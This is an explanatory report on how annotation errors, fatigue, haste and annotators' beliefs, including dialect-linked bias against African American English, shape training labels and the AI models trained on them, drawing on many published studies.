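# How Labelling Errors and Annotator Bias Enter AI Models and Grow in Use

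## How human judgements become training labels

Supervised learning is a standard way of building AI models that sort, score or predict. Developers gather examples, such as social media posts, X-ray images or job applications, and give each one a label, which is the answer they want the model to give. A training program then adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and the developers use it on cases that nobody has labelled. Social media companies use such models to find posts they want to remove, and employers, lenders and hospitals use them to help make decisions about people. Chatbots also depend on human labels when developers tune them towards answers that people prefer.

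Many of these labels come from people, who misread things, get tired, disagree and have prejudices. The training program works from the label alone, so it gives wrong labels as much weight as right ones. The model may then repeat a mistake in thousands of later decisions, although different people's mistakes often cancel out. Whether they do depends largely on the kind of mistake, and therefore on how the labels were produced.

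Researchers call the work of attaching labels annotation, and the people who do it annotators. Beck (2023), *Quality aspects of annotated data*, lists the people who do this work as researchers, domain experts such as doctors, company employees, student assistants and, very often, crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The job resembles filling in a survey, since the annotator looks at an item and picks from a fixed set of responses. Language models now do some of this work too. In one project described in Beck (2025), *Improving Annotation Quality*, a language model extracted emission figures from company reports, and people without specialist training checked the figures.

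### One post, from instructions to prediction

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected English-language tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. One tweet, which they reworded slightly to prevent tracing, read "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)".

The researchers' written instructions gave annotators two options, offensive or normal, and defined offensive as profane, rude, violent or vulgar language used to insult or debase a person or group, including sarcasm meant to hurt. They also told annotators to set their own political views aside. Five native English speakers from the United States then judged each tweet through Mechanical Turk. Every batch of five tweets included one that three expert linguists had already labelled unanimously. The researchers discarded the batch if an annotator got that tweet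 wrong, and discarded all the work of anyone who scored below 70% on these checks.

Three of the five annotators found the Fox News tweet inoffensive and two found it offensive. Majority vote, the usual way of turning several judgements into one, gives the tweet the label "not offensive" and discards the two dissenting votes.

Leonardelli and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to sorting text, on the labelled tweets. The training program feeds the model a tweet, compares the model's output with the label, and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this for each tweet, over many passes. The trained model classifies new posts using the patterns it learned from the labelled ones. If one of the three annotators had voted the other way, training on the Fox News tweet would have adjusted the model in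 the opposite direction.

Such narrow votes were common. The annotators were unanimous on about 43% of the 10,753 tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. The researchers had deliberately picked many difficult tweets, and they estimated that only about 12% of tweets in the stream they drew from would split three to two. The model did badly on the three-to-two tweets, with an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.86 on unanimous ones. F1 falls when a model misses posts that belong to a class or wrongly adds posts that don't, and a perfect score is 1. The three-to-two labels still carried some information. A model trained only on those tweets scored 0.64, compared with about 0.51 when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones.

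Other teams set up the same job differently. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, began with two annotators per tweet and added a third when the first two differed on any part of a three-part label, which happened about 40% of the time. They also counted all profanity as offensive, whether or not it had a target. Leonardelli's annotators voted three to two that "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" was offensive. The two dissenters could defend their label under Leonardelli's definition, since the swearing insults nobody, but they would have been wrong under Zampieri's rule.

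### What makes a label wrong

Whether an annotator's judgement is wrong depends on the question the annotator had to answer. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed how much the question matters by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. They asked the first group whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and its members agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. The second group had to apply detailed written criteria and reached 94% agreement. The third group had the same question as the second but only a short definition, and its agreement was 72.5%, no higher than the first group's.

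If the task is to apply a rule, a label that breaks the rule is wrong, even if the annotator meant it sincerely. When annotators are asked for their own view, a label is wrong only if it misreports that view, for example through a misclick or a misreading, so holding a minority view is not an error. Leonardelli's instructions fall between the two, since they include both a short definition and a question about what the annotator would find offensive. It is therefore hard to say which annotators, if any, mislabelled the Fox News tweet.

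Past human decisions make a different kind of label. An employer's archive of applicants, each marked hired or rejected, can train a model to screen new ones. The archive may record the employer's decisions perfectly, but a developer who wants to find suitable applicants is treating it as a record of suitability. The label is then wrong whenever the recruiter misjudged someone, for whatever reason. Recruiters did not make these decisions to train a model, so there may be no written rule to check them against and no second opinion on the same applicant.

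Labels can also come from recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. These records can contain clerical errors, such as a payment credited to the wrong account. A correct record can also mislead, either because it stands in for the quantity that matters (a proxy label) or because it exists only for people selected by an earlier decision (selective labels).

A preference label records which of two answers from a language model a rater thought better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide a chatbot's training. A label can fairly be called an error if the rater missed a false statement in one of the answers, but when the choice is between a brief answer and a warm one, there may be no fact to get wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which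 raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. A label is also wrong if it records an AI's choice in a dataset meant to show what humans prefer, even if most humans would have chosen the same answer.

In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank calls defensible differences between annotators "human label variation" and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Telling them apart takes extra work because both look the same in the data. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues asked annotators to decide whether one sentence follows from another, explain every label, and later judge whether the labels and explanations were valid. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), Chew, Eckman and colleagues reanalysed the results, counting a label as an error if the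 annotator who gave it later rejected it. Annotators varied widely in how often they rejected their own labels, but the choice of sentences made almost no difference. The evidence is thin, with only four annotators, but it is consistent with the idea that much of the disagreement came from the annotators rather than from hard sentences.

Even a real problem with a label may not be the annotator's fault. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They distinguish three problems: annotators fail to follow instructions, the instructions leave the answer open, or the item lacks information the annotator needs. One of Leonardelli's tweets is a clear example of the third: "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" Without the surrounding conversation, nobody can tell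 whether this is abuse or a joke between friends, so retraining the annotators would not help.

### Random, systematic and group-dependent error

The pattern of labelling errors can matter more than their number. A random error, such as a slip of the mouse, is independent of other errors and of who or what the annotator is labelling. A systematic error recurs in the same direction for the same kind of case. For example, an annotator who takes sarcasm literally will repeatedly mark sarcastic insults as harmless. Group-dependent error is systematic error whose rate differs between groups of people, as when annotators mark harmless posts as offensive more often if the writer uses a particular dialect.

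Chew and colleagues borrow a model from the study of psychological tests to describe where such errors come from. An annotator's tendency to give the right label is a sum of four terms:

tendency = true label + difficulty of the item + stable habits of the annotator + passing state of the annotator

An annotator's passing state, such as tiredness or distraction, produces random error in the simplest case, where the same person labels the same item correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. An annotator's stable habits produce repeated errors, which other annotators can outvote. A difficult item can cause every annotator to make a mistake. Examples include blurred images and the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.

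Majority voting reduces some kinds of labelling error but does nothing about others. Suppose three annotators label every post and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, or if all three do, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The total is 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single annotator. With five such annotators, it would fall to 5.8%.

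Now suppose the three annotators mislabel the same 20% of posts because the same turn of phrase misleads all of them. They agree on every post, but the majority label is still wrong 20% of the time. Adding a hundred more annotators who misread the phrase in the same way would not lower that error rate.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each annotator is wrong | 20% | 20% |
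| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 20% |
| All three annotators agree | 52% | 100% |

Voting can also leave one group relatively worse off. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of posts by one group of writers and 30% of posts by another, and err independently within each group. A majority vote of three annotators cuts these rates to 2.8% and 21.6%. Both groups are better off, but the second group's error rate has gone from three times the first's to nearly eight times. And if annotators get some kind of post wrong more than half the time, voting raises the error rate, for example from 60% to 64.8%.

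### Why agreement does not show that labels are right

People who run annotation projects seldom know the true labels. If they did, they would not need annotators. What they can check is inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often annotators give the same item the same label. A raw percentage flatters them when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who nearly always choose it will often match by luck. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out as

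κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the share of items on which two annotators agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score drastically. For *BAIT* (2026), a dataset about cognitive biases in news, two annotators checked 50 articles for appeals to the bandwagon effect, the tendency to do what others do. They agreed on 45 of the 50. But one had marked only three articles and the other four, so chance alone would have produced 87% agreement, and kappa is only 0.23. The counts imply that they marked just one article in common. Röttger's annotators who gave their own opinions agreed 74% of the time but scored 0.20 on a version of kappa for larger groups. Those who used the detailed criteria scored 0.78.

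*Reliability Measurement without Limits*, by Reidsma and Carletta, criticised many researchers in computational linguistics for treating a score of 0.8 as a guarantee that data are fit for use. The three imaginary annotators show why this is risky. If both labels are equally common, the annotators get a kappa of only 0.36 when their errors are independent and a perfect 1 when they share the same errors. Yet the dataset with shared errors, which passes the 0.8 test, has almost twice as many wrong labels after the vote.

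Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently people apply a labelling scheme. Validity is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture, and trying to increase reliability can reduce validity. One of Harvey's interviewees had worked on a team that searched trial transcripts for sexual stereotypes about women. The team decided to label longer stretches of text because that would raise agreement. A remark that came up three times in one exchange was then counted only once, even though, the interviewee pointed out, hearing something repeatedly affects a listener more.

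Two groups of annotators can each be consistent internally and still barely agree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as fluency and relevance. On average, a crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other crowdworkers, and an expert's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with those of the other experts. The correlation between the two panels' average ratings was no higher than 0.072 on any quality. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, whereas the experts' scores did vary with the system. The experts had an advantage in appearing consistent because they saw one another's scores before a second round of rating.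 Their agreement on a separate chance-corrected measure rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. Narayanan could not establish why the panels diverged or whether either was right.

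## Mistakes, fatigue and haste in labelling work

### How many labels are wrong

To find out how many labels in a dataset are wrong, people have to recheck the items. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used test sets, which are labelled examples that researchers keep out of training and use to score the finished model. Rechecking everything would have cost too much, so the team first used models' predictions to pick out doubtful labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each doubtful item (or, in the two largest datasets, at each item in a random sample) and chose between the original label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

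On average, 51% of the doubtful labels were errors by this test, and the error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher because nobody rechecked the labels that the models had not flagged. The lowest rate was 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the highest was about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to compare image recognition models, 2,916 of 50,000 labels (nearly 6%) were errors by the same test.

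Not all of these were plain mistakes. For about half of the ImageNet errors, most of the workers preferred the model's suggestion. For the others, they saw both objects in the picture, saw neither, or could not agree. Among the IMDb film reviews, the workers reached no majority answer on 552 of the 725 supposed errors, so many of these may be defensible differences of opinion. Northcutt and colleagues judged most of the clear errors to be systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

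More recent test sets can be much worse, partly because of how researchers build them. ImageNet-Hard, from 2023, gathers images that models tend to get wrong. A model that correctly names the animal in a mislabelled photograph appears to have failed, so a search for failures also collects bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared labels with boxes that human annotators had drawn around the objects in the images. It counted a label as wrong if none of the names that ImageNet-Hard accepts for the image matched a boxed object. It also tested how well AI models could judge the labels. On one set of images, 32% of the labels were wrong, but the models rejected only 17%. They missed 60% of the wrong labels, and about a quarter of the labels they rejected were right.

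Models can also miss errors that annotators make consistently. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Nobody had specified the boundaries between categories, so annotators repeated the same errors throughout the collection. A model trained on those labels learns the same errors and assigns high confidence to the wrong labels. The method that Northcutt and colleagues used depends on most labels being right, so it cannot measure the error rate here, and people have to review the documents themselves.

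When people check a random sample of labels, they don't need a model to choose which ones to check. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which examines datasets for locating objects in images, a human expert checked 200 randomly chosen labels and counted only those that were certainly wrong. This method gives an imprecise estimate, because if an expert finds ten errors among 200 labels, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

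### Long spells and long careers

Audits count wrong labels but seldom reveal why annotators gave them. The largest study of whether annotators tire found almost no decline in the quality of their work, even though the work is repetitive and some people do it for weeks. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed nearly nine million annotations by Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote short descriptions of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. Other workers decided by majority vote whether each description or answer was true.

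The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours. Their average accuracy on descriptions fell from 97.9% when they began to 96.6% when they stopped. On questions and answers it fell from 88.4% to 87.5%, and on checking it rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. The busiest 1% of description writers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,134 workers to test whether people do only enough to get paid. They varied the accuracy required for acceptance and whether workers could see how they were doing. Workers kept to their usual quality whatever the threshold, and those who fell short of a high threshold tended to quit. Quality was so stable that a worker's average on the first five tasks predicted their average on the last tenth of their tasks with a mean error of 3.4 percentage points.

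However, the study could easily have missed tiredness within a single day. It divided each worker's whole history on a task into stages, and one stage could include many sittings, so differences between fresh and tired work would average out. It also set a low bar for quality, which a tired worker could still meet by writing something true but less interesting about a picture. Its data showed a slight sign of this, as the share of two-word phrases that workers did not repeat from one description task to the next fell from 82.4% to 78.4%.

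Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) looked at shorter periods in *The Crowd is Made of People*. They work at Microsoft Bing, where hired judges rate how well web pages answer a search. The judges use a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. The judges were trained, paid by the hour and regularly audited, so they had little reason to rush. Their ratings still varied with circumstances unrelated to the quality of a page.

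| Circumstance | Effect on judges' answers |
| --- | --- |
| Time of day | From 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.0 point below average to 1.2 above |
| Each further hour in a sitting | 1.1 points higher |
| Each further page from the same website | 0.5 points higher |
| Each further kind of task in a day | 0.3% lower accuracy on test questions |

Ratings were lowest between 2 and 6 in the morning. This pattern remained when the researchers allowed for differences between judges, so harsher judges working at night does not fully explain it. As a sitting went on, judges also worked faster and their ratings varied less, which suggests they had begun to assume pages were good enough instead of checking them. The link with task switching is harder to interpret, because judges who are doing badly at one task may move to another.

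The first rating in a sitting also influenced the ones after it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Although the system presented pages in random order, judges who began with a "perfect" were 47% more likely than usual to give that rating again. The influence faded after about ten pages. Position also affected judges' preferences when they compared two pages of search results side by side. In a test with 1,000 untrained judges, 32% preferred a page with a glaring green background when it was on the left, but 21% did when it was on the right. Among experienced judges, being on the left raised preference by only about 2%.

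These results suggest that a passing state such as tiredness can push many people's labels in the same direction, so the resulting errors are not always random. Left-side bias has a known direction, so the usual remedy is simply to show each option equally often on each side. The effects of tiredness are harder to balance out because an employer may not know when or for how long people have been working.

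Professional image annotators disagreed with the majority less often as they worked, and then more often. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied 94 people who answered about a million questions on street scenes over six days, such as whether a figure was a human being or a statue. Each answer took 0.9 seconds on average, and 4.2% of answers differed from the majority's, counting "can't solve" as a difference. The researchers counted work as one sitting if it included no break of more than ten minutes. Their estimates imply that the odds of disagreeing drop by nearly 40% over roughly the first hour and a half of a sitting and return to the starting level after a little more than three hours. About half of the sittings in the main part of the study lasted no more than 41 minutes, so they ended while disagreement was still falling.

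A smaller set of answers, from 18 annotators over two days, gave no clear evidence of fatigue. A simple analysis showed more disagreement after long spells of work, but the effect disappeared once Liao and colleagues accounted for who was answering. In both datasets, differences between annotators and between images predicted disagreement far better than time at work did. Thomas and colleagues also found larger differences between judges than between times of day. After they allowed for the time of day, the middle half of judges still spanned 15 points in how generously they rated pages.

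### Agreement that falls over weeks

The steepest decline occurred in a small project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three students to label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The students, all native speakers, did a training round and then worked through seven batches between March and May. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the biggest drop between the fourth and fifth. Agreement over the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale but does not show the decline.

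The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but most of that fall came before agreement dropped, and the students labelled the tweets they disagreed on no faster than the others. Tweet length made almost no difference either. Two of the students gave slightly longer runs of the same label towards the end, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. Their average runs grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Given the mix of labels in the final dataset, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6.

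The best predictor of agreement was how close together the three students labelled a tweet. When all three labelled it within a minute, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and draw the line between "negative" and "neutral" in a similar place. Exams and deadlines may have spread the later work over more days.

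This explanation is plausible, but the data are not enough to confirm it. The gaps were short mainly in the early batches, so anything else that changed over those ten weeks could have caused the decline. The students may also have sat together and talked, which could explain the near-perfect agreement within a minute even though the software hid their labels from one another. Lower agreement also does not prove that more of the final labels were wrong.

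### Why the findings differ

Much of the conflict arises because the teams studied different lengths of time. Hata and colleagues compared stages of a worker's whole career on a task, while Thomas and colleagues and Liao and colleagues studied single sittings. A person can tire every afternoon, recover overnight and be just as accurate in the sixth month as in the first.

The quality of the labels also depends on which annotators keep working. Mechanical Turk workers can stop whenever they like, and in the experiment by Hata and colleagues the weaker ones often did. An analysis restricted to people who completed at least 100 tasks leaves out anyone who got bored or discouraged and quit early. The Setswana project had only three annotators, who all worked to the end through a busy term, so any decline in their work ended up in the data.

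The measures of quality also differ. A rise of 1.1 points an hour at Bing is equivalent to about one page in 23 moving up a step on the five-point scale. Such a shift would barely show in a count of true and false image descriptions, but Thomas and colleagues often compare versions of a search engine that are only a few points apart. Agreement between annotators can fall even if each of them works as carefully as before, because they may come to understand a category differently. This is more likely in tasks where the boundaries between categories are unclear. In the Setswana project, the most common disagreement by far was over whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

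Pay is a less convincing explanation on this evidence. Hata's workers were paid per task and earned about $6 an hour, while the Bing judges and the Setswana students were paid by the hour. Hourly pay removes a reason to hurry, yet the labels that shifted came from the hourly workers. The projects also differed in many other ways, and none of the teams compared people doing the same work at different rates, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pay.

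Together, the studies suggest that tiredness can change an annotator's labels within a sitting, but usually by less than annotators differ from one another. They give little support to the idea that annotators inevitably get worse the longer they do the job.

### Practice

Some annotators improve, as the first hour of work in Liao's larger dataset suggests. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of practice directly by having people label the same material twice. The 25 annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written conversations aimed at teenagers. Over four weeks, they labelled 30 conversations, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again.

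On the second attempt, the annotators took an average of 5.9 minutes per conversation, down from 6.6, and were more confident in their answers. But their agreement with one another hardly changed, going from 0.319 to 0.327 on a chance-corrected scale. It rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts and was flat among everyone else. The experts also wrote fuller comments. On average, annotators kept only about 65% of their own labels from the first attempt.

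To see whether practice made the labels more useful, Markiewicz and colleagues showed 30 labelled conversations to a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and asked it to find the techniques in the conversations from the middle of the project. They scored how far its answers overlapped with the annotators' majority labels, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The model scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the later ones. A smaller model, Llama 3.1, scored 0.268 after further training on the early labels and 0.275 after further training on the later ones.

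These gains are small and may not mean that the later labels were more correct. The same annotators had labelled the test conversations, after a session in which the researchers answered their questions about the task. Their later labels could match the test labels better only because both followed habits the annotators had developed during the work. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers accepted any technique marked by two of the five annotators, instead of requiring three.

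### Haste

People may work faster because they have become skilled or because they have stopped trying, so timing them as they work cannot show how haste affects labels. Chang, Yang and Igarashi ran an experiment instead, in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles*. They had 24 people label the same 100 handwritten digits, 100 small pictures of clothes and 100 old-style handwritten Japanese characters. Twelve worked as quickly as they could, with a five-second timer to hurry them. The other twelve worked as carefully as they could, with no time limit and 50% more pay.

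Taking care helped only with the clothes, where 77% of the careful labels were right, compared with 72% of the quick ones. The careful labels took about 37% longer. Both groups got 97.6% of the digits right. On the Japanese characters, careful annotators spent about 80% longer and got 60% right, compared with 58% for the quick group, a difference that could easily be chance. Extra time helps when an annotator can work out the answer by looking harder, but not when the answer is already obvious or the annotator lacks the knowledge to find it.

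Chang and colleagues then trained three simple kinds of model on each set of labels and tested them on 10,000 other images of each type. Models trained on the careful labels classified between 2.2 and 4.75 percentage points more of the clothes correctly. On digits and characters, the difference was never more than 0.2 points. The experiment links annotators' working conditions to the accuracy of the resulting models, which studies of fatigue rarely do. But it was small, and the models were much simpler than those in wide use today. The careful group also had both more time and more money, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

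Practice helped here too. Careful annotators labelled 74% of the first 50 pictures of clothes correctly and 80% of the next 50, and they spent less time on the second set. This is another reason not to treat speed by itself as a warning sign.

### Strain that many raters share

In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally moves by about 0.1 points a day dropped by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The change came mainly from judges in a few countries, and the score recovered when Thomas and colleagues collected new labels. A major religious festival had begun at the time of the drop. Fasting or disrupted sleep might have affected many judges at once, but the researchers could not interview them and do not know the cause.

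Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain on raters could also affect the preference labels developers use to tune chatbots. Many raters work for the same contractors, under the same schedules and pressures, and some may read distressing material for long periods. If the strain changes which answers they prefer, it could shift many raters' choices in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this rater state bias. Its cause would come and go, unlike a rater's beliefs or background.

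Their basic calculation is short. Let p₀ be the probability that unstrained raters prefer answer A to answer B, f the share of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The average preference in the data is then

p = p₀ + fδ

Suppose raters would normally split evenly between two answers, A and B. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the overall preference for A becomes 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53, or 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise but does not bring it back to 50%.

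Shared conditions also mean that a large workforce provides less information than its size suggests. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within each group is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how common such strain is among preference raters, how it affects their choices or how strongly their ratings are correlated.

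Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, offer unconditional validation and are slow to give practical advice. The preference should grow as raters see more distressing material. Chatbots trained on these ratings should show the pattern most strongly when users write about grief, abuse or loneliness, and only weakly when they ask for ordinary information. A rise in warmth across all topics would point to another explanation, such as a company's decision to make its chatbot friendlier.

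No direct evidence supports the hypothesis yet. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and it does not show that strain changed any preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot to check whether their measures can reliably detect the predicted style. It would put 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, saved at successive stages of training. The pilot could not show that strained raters caused the style, because the versions also differ in training data and methods. Testing the cause would require companies' records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, or an experiment comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions.

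## Annotators' beliefs and instructions as sources of bias

Unlike tiredness, an annotator's beliefs and a project's instructions usually stay the same from the first batch of labels to the last. If these lead annotators to judge one group's posts more harshly than another's, they create group-dependent error, which a majority vote may not remove. Offensive language is the clearest case because researchers have measured each step, from annotators' beliefs to their labels to the behaviour of the trained models.

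Much of this research concerns African American English (AAE), a group of dialects used by many Black Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tried out Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that had learned from crowdworkers' labels to score how toxic a comment is. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, at 95%.

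### Dialect, labels and false alarms

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. A separate program estimated from each tweet's wording how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Its correlations with "hate speech" and "hateful" were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so annotators mainly linked the dialect with offensive or abusive language.

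The researchers then trained a model on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first model classified 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of those in "white-aligned" English, meaning wording typical of places where most residents are white. The second model wrongly classified 26% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. These error rates were measured against the annotators' labels, so if annotators had already marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true rate of false alarms would be higher.

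Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple model on each of five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran each model on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in black-aligned English and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. All five models applied negative labels more often to the black-aligned tweets, with one small exception for the label "racism". Among the main negative labels, the gap was narrowest for harassment (3.2% of black-aligned tweets against 2.3% of white-aligned ones) and widest for offensive language (17.3% against 6.5%). Choosing annotators for their expertise did not prevent the problem. A model trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists called 2.3% of black-aligned tweets sexist, compared with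 1.2% of white-aligned ones.

These gaps do not prove that annotators mislabelled anything. Researchers found many of the tweets by searching for words on lists of hateful terms, and some of those words are common and often harmless in AAE. One variant of the n-word appeared 15 times as often in the black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. Such a search finds few everyday AAE tweets, so a model's training data may contain almost no AAE without a listed word.

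To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets containing "bitch", the model trained on the largest collection flagged nearly everything from both groups, but it labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, its more serious category, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Other words in the tweets could still account for some of that difference.

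The way researchers gather posts may even determine which dialect looks worse. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) report in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* that annotators labelled only 3% of AAE tweets in the 25,000-tweet collection neutral, compared with 52% of those in standard American English. But in HateXplain, which includes posts from Gab, a social network known for hosting far-right groups, the figures were 46% for AAE and 38% for standard English.

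Maronikolakis and colleagues also trained a model on equal numbers of AAE and standard English tweets from the 25,000-tweet collection. It still classified 95% of AAE tweets as offensive, and they suggest that biased annotation could be the reason. However, they had kept each group's original mix of labels, so nearly all the AAE examples were still marked offensive. The model would have learned the same pattern whether that mix came from the annotators or from the keyword searches.

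### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested the annotators directly. They took 1,351 tweets from their two collections and had five Mechanical Turk workers judge each one under each of three conditions, with different workers each time. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race.

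Workers in the first group answered that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% in the group that knew the dialect and 30.1% in the group that considered race. Workers were less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves. Only the hint about race clearly lowered this share, to 18.0% compared with 26.9% in the first group.

Because the tweets were the same in all three conditions, keyword searches cannot explain the change. The workers may have realised that a phrase was harmless in AAE. They may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment did not test how many false alarms a model trained on the new labels would avoid.

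### Racial attitudes and stereotypes

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied annotators' beliefs. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were in AAE, five were anti-Black and five contained swearing. Participants also completed several questionnaires, including an established scale of racist beliefs that covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

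People with higher scores on this scale rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Between a quarter and a third of the variation in these ratings was associated with people's scores, a share found by squaring the correlations. High scorers also rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09, or less than 1% of the variation), but not as detectably more offensive.

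In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators rating each post. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, but the link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings fell just short of statistical significance. In the first study, Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found AAE. Annotators' racist attitudes therefore seem to be a much better explanation for missed racism than for AAE being wrongly rated as offensive.

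Annotators' stereotypes about the group a post discusses can also affect their labels. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 US adults to rate typical members of eight groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and liberals, for intelligence and three kinds of warmth. The same people then decided whether 56 Gab posts, seven about each group, were hate speech. Each extra point for a group's intelligence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate speech labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Annotators seem to have been less alert to hatred of groups they considered less intelligent.

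Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found the opposite tendency in 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained annotators, all psychology research assistants. They had no record of these annotators' own stereotypes, so they measured how closely Wikipedia text associated each group's name with words for competence. The majority label was more often "hate speech" when a post mentioned a group less closely associated with competence. The training had emphasised the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, which could explain the reversal, but Gab users may also have directed more hatred at those groups.

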